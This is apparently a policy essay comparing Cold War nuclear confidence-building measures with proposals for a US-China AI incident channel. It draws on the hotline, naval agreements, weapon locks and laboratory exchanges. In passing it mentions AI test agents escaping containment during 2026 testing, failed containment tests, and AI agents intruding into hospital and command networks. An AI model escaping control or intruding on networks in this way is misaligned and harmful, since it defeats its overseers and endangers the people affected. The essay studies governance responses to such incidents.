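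This approach works best for precautions that are worth taking whatever the rival does. A laboratory gains by keeping its test agents off the open internet even if no Chinese laboratory does the same. The approach works less well for precautions that would put a country at a disadvantage. If making a model safe would take six months and the rival is six months behind, self-interest conflicts with safety, and the two governments face the same game again. Parallel action also needs specialists in the talks, since a trade negotiator cannot judge whether the other side's tests are serious. Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough as the technology advances.

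A state can also reduce its need for trust by making itself harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its defences against an adversary's AI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. If such defences raised the value of being left behind from 0 to 0.5 in the original game, restraint would be the better choice when the chance of the rival also showing restraint was above 1/3, instead of 1/2. Fear of disaster lowered the threshold by the same amount. A government can build these defences alone, without inspections. Jervis cautions that the protection should be passive. Patched software and vaccine stocks threaten nobody, but a state that feels safe because it has overwhelming power will frighten its rival into arming.

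The two countries could also strike a bargain that each would keep out of self-interest. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model an arrangement in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The lagging country keeps its promise because breaking it would end the flow of knowledge. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between the two countries. It would also require Washington to give China useful technology, which current US policy is to withhold.

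Jervis advises rivals who might cooperate to divide a large exchange into many small ones, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. The Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao similarly recommends beginning with less sensitive subjects, and suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". But working together on a subject like flood forecasting would teach American and Chinese officials little about each other's laboratories. They would learn more if each government gave the other a report on one failed containment test, because each would have to admit a fault in its own country's AI and could then see whether the other used the admission against it.

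## What earlier cooperation between rivals shows

Distrust alone does not explain which efforts at cooperation between rivals succeeded. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, less than a year after nearly going to war over Cuba. Some of their safety agreements lasted for decades, although each side kept nuclear missiles aimed at the other. American cooperation with China on nuclear safety and military crises has a weaker record, even though the two countries were on better terms in the 1990s than Washington and Moscow were in the 1960s.

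### The hotline

According to Miller (2020), people had suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow as early as 1958, without success. During the Cuban crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On 12 December the United States proposed a direct line to an international disarmament committee, and the two governments signed an agreement to set it up the following June. Until then their arms control talks had been fruitless, Miller writes, because the two sides saw different problems and wanted different things.

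The United States and the Soviet Union both feared that a late message could start a war, so they set up a hotline, which didn't require either to give up any weapons. They exchanged teleprinter equipment, and each side wrote in its own language. They encrypted the messages with keys on single-use tape, so neither had to show the other how its more sensitive ciphers worked.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading there were going to investigate. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could follow the aircraft, so Moscow could check the message against what its own forces saw.

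In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes them as a secure, 24-hour link for notices related to arms control agreements. Staff on both sides handle routine messages, such as warnings of missile tests, so they will already know the system in a crisis.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the planned AI incident channel as a "confidence-building measure", a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other without changing the balance of power. On this view, the channel's lack of verification is not a serious fault, because neither government is giving up anything that the other needs to check. For the same reason, the channel would not slow an AI race.

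### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, each navy promised not to aim its guns or missile launchers at the other's ships in mock attacks, to use agreed signals, and to warn of dangerous exercises. The agreement left both navies the freedom they valued most. It set no minimum distance between ships, did not cover submerged submarines, and did not limit where either fleet could sail.

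Naval officers from the two countries met every year to go over what had gone wrong. By the usual estimate, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year soon after the agreement. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of the fall. But the officers went on meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when relations were bad again, so the arrangement did not depend on goodwill between the governments. It also did not settle their disputes, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

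### Helping a rival lock its weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, but the United States kept its designs secret.

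Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's test site in the early 1980s and brought back to Washington a Chinese request for help with locks for its nuclear weapons. Energy Department officials refused, saying the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). By 1994, Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, thought China might have obtained help with locks from Russia. If so, the refusal did not keep the technology from China, and Washington lost a chance to learn how China guarded its weapons.

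In a 2024 study, *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared the Soviet Union and later Russia, which the United States helped with nuclear safety, with China, which it failed to help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) explains his finding that the complexity of a safety technology affects how easily rivals can share it. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but a complex safety device has to fit the weapon around it, so specialists from both countries must work together closely. This takes much more trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. American and Russian weapons scientists worked together this closely in the 1990s to protect Russia's nuclear materials.

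Ding's explanation is plausible, but complexity was not the only difference between the cases. Russia in the 1990s was weak, short of money and in danger of losing track of its own nuclear material. Officials in Washington worried that China was spying on the United States and helping the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of technical complexity from that of politics.

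If Ding is right, some AI safety knowledge should be easy to share. "Keep test agents off the open internet" is a simple idea, like the idea of a lock. A method for controlling one model is more like the lock itself, because it may depend on how the developer trained that model. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the locks. It recommends discussing risk management and incident reporting as safer than giving technical help, because that help might also advance China's AI.

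### The laboratory exchanges

Hecker first went to China in March 1994, when the Soviet collapse had made the theft of nuclear material an urgent worry. At a civilian institute in Beijing, he found safety and security practices lax or nonexistent. In October he took four colleagues to China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. China tested a nuclear device that week, though Hecker did not know it at the time.

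The Chinese scientists mostly wanted to collaborate on basic science, including lasers, shock waves and computational physics. The State Department allowed work only on nonproliferation and on safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 specialists from both countries spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to guard and account for nuclear material.

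The exchanges ended the next year. A committee of the US House of Representatives under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen designs for advanced American warheads. A panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and had probably developed weapons faster because of it. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and noted that scientific contacts could be valuable for safety. American agencies discouraged contacts anyway, and Beijing cut its ties with the American laboratories for several years. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos itself.

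When the two sides tried to restart their cooperation in 2004, Qian Shaojun, the Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research, required a letter from a senior American official stating that the earlier work had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, persuaded the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

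Civilian cooperation recovered, and American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

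Hecker helped to create the laboratory programme and has a reason to stress its value, but he also admits its limits. China's weapons laboratory had about 20,000 employees, and its former director told him that only around 100 of them worked on nuclear security, so the subjects open to cooperation were a small part of the laboratory's work. Hecker also recalls that his Chinese colleagues at first considered nuclear terrorism a foreign problem, and that it took several visits and workshops to persuade them otherwise. Contact between experts can therefore help to create a shared concern as well as act on one. This is encouraging for AI, where the two governments worry about different risks.

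### Calls that nobody answered

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, telephoned Chinese officials for hours but could not reach anyone with authority to talk.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and Beijing declined. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

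The two failures probably had different causes. In 2001 Chinese officials may have been waiting for instructions from their leaders, whereas in 2023 the refusal was a political decision. Americans see a crisis line as a tool for the worst moments. Beijing has sometimes treated talks as something the other side must earn, which fits its preference for defining the relationship before cooperating. A crisis line for AI could fail in the same way even if the equipment worked.

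Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They recommend a standing AI dialogue informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. The maritime talks have lasted, but with breaks. Beijing cancelled a meeting in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed in 2024. This record shows that a dialogue can survive a quarrel, but it is little evidence that the dialogue will be available during one. Even with the agreement in place, Chinese officials did not answer American calls after a midair collision between the two countries' military aircraft in 2001.

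### Conditions that recur

| Condition | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides had felt the danger themselves | The hotline, after Cuba; the naval rules, after collisions | The first talks with China on nuclear terrorism |
| Each side could keep its most valuable secrets | The hotline's single-use keys; the exclusion of submarines | Detailed help with weapon locks |
| The people talking controlled the dangerous equipment | The yearly meetings of naval officers | The ambassador's calls in 2001 |
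| Both sides knew what called for a message | Notices under arms control agreements | The balloon in 2023 |
| Leaders protected the contact from other disputes | The naval meetings of the early 1980s | The laboratory exchanges after the Cox report |

AI has not yet frightened both governments as the Cuban missile crisis did. The intrusions of summer 2026 mostly hit organisations in the United States and allied countries, and Beijing says it knows nothing of the reported near miss over its cargo ship. Xiao has proposed that the two countries run exercises, jointly or in parallel, in which officials respond to an AI failure that looks like an attack. The exercises would be less frightening than a real crisis, but they could show officials on both sides how little they would know in the first hour.

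Private control of the technology is a more serious difference. A Soviet admiral could order his captains to stop aiming at American ships, but the US Treasury Secretary cannot give such orders to a laboratory's engineers. Al-Sayed points out that the nuclear centres carried news of what governments had done, while some of the recent AI intrusions became known only because companies reported them. She concludes that a similar channel for AI would be pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. This is too strong, since a government can also pass on what it learns from its own spies or from a victim, though often late.

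The earlier cases help clarify Christopher LaRoche's objection in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about missing criteria for AI alerts. A missile test is an unmistakable event with a planned date, whereas an AI incident may begin as odd network traffic and not look serious until a week later.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes criteria for issuing alerts. They cover irreversible harm that reaches beyond one jurisdiction, and near misses that reveal a poorly controlled risk relevant to other countries or developers. Several of the escapes during testing in 2026 would probably have met the near-miss criterion. The paper also compares its criteria with the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, and finds that rules that leave the decision to developers can systematically miss or misclassify incidents. A shared definition would therefore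 not be enough if companies alone applied it.

Software also changes what each side can safely share. A country that received the design of a lock still had to build it, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in hours. This makes joint work on models riskier than the laboratory exchanges were. Easy copying also has an advantage, because engineers can immediately send a software fix or a list of hijacked computers across the world, and the recipient can use it without learning how the sender's best model works.

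The naval comparison is weakest on attribution. Warships fly flags and radar can follow an aircraft, but an AI agent on a hospital network carries no mark identifying who sent it. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reported that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to judge whether the other government was behind it. Johnson's message in 1967 helped because Moscow could check it, and the government receiving an AI warning would need to be able to check it too.

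Political protection may be the hardest condition to meet, because American officials already accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models. One new spying case could do to an AI exchange what the Cox report did to the nuclear one. A modest precaution, suggested by General Qian's letter, would be for the two governments to record from the start what each gains. A later administration would then find it harder to say that only China had benefited.

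### The case against the comparison

Supporters of an AI hotline have drawn on the Cold War. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, wrote that the two countries could look to the past for ways to reduce AI risks. Critics think nuclear history is a poor guide. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that use it to draw lessons for AI governance, sets out the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

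These differences count heavily against copying nuclear inspections, which rely on rare materials and large facilities. They matter less for a hotline, because two governments can exchange a warning without counting each other's models.

Hatz replies that comparing the two technologies can be useful even where they differ, because the comparison supplies concepts, shows what is likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is reasonable, but she selected works written to find lessons in nuclear history, so her review cannot show how often such a search finds none.

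One of the failures she covers is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. According to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same study concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. China could raise the Soviet objection to Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI while export controls preserve the American lead. An agreement to keep dangerous models from criminals would be more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, many countries without nuclear weapons resented that treaty, and countries without frontier AI could resent such an agreement too.
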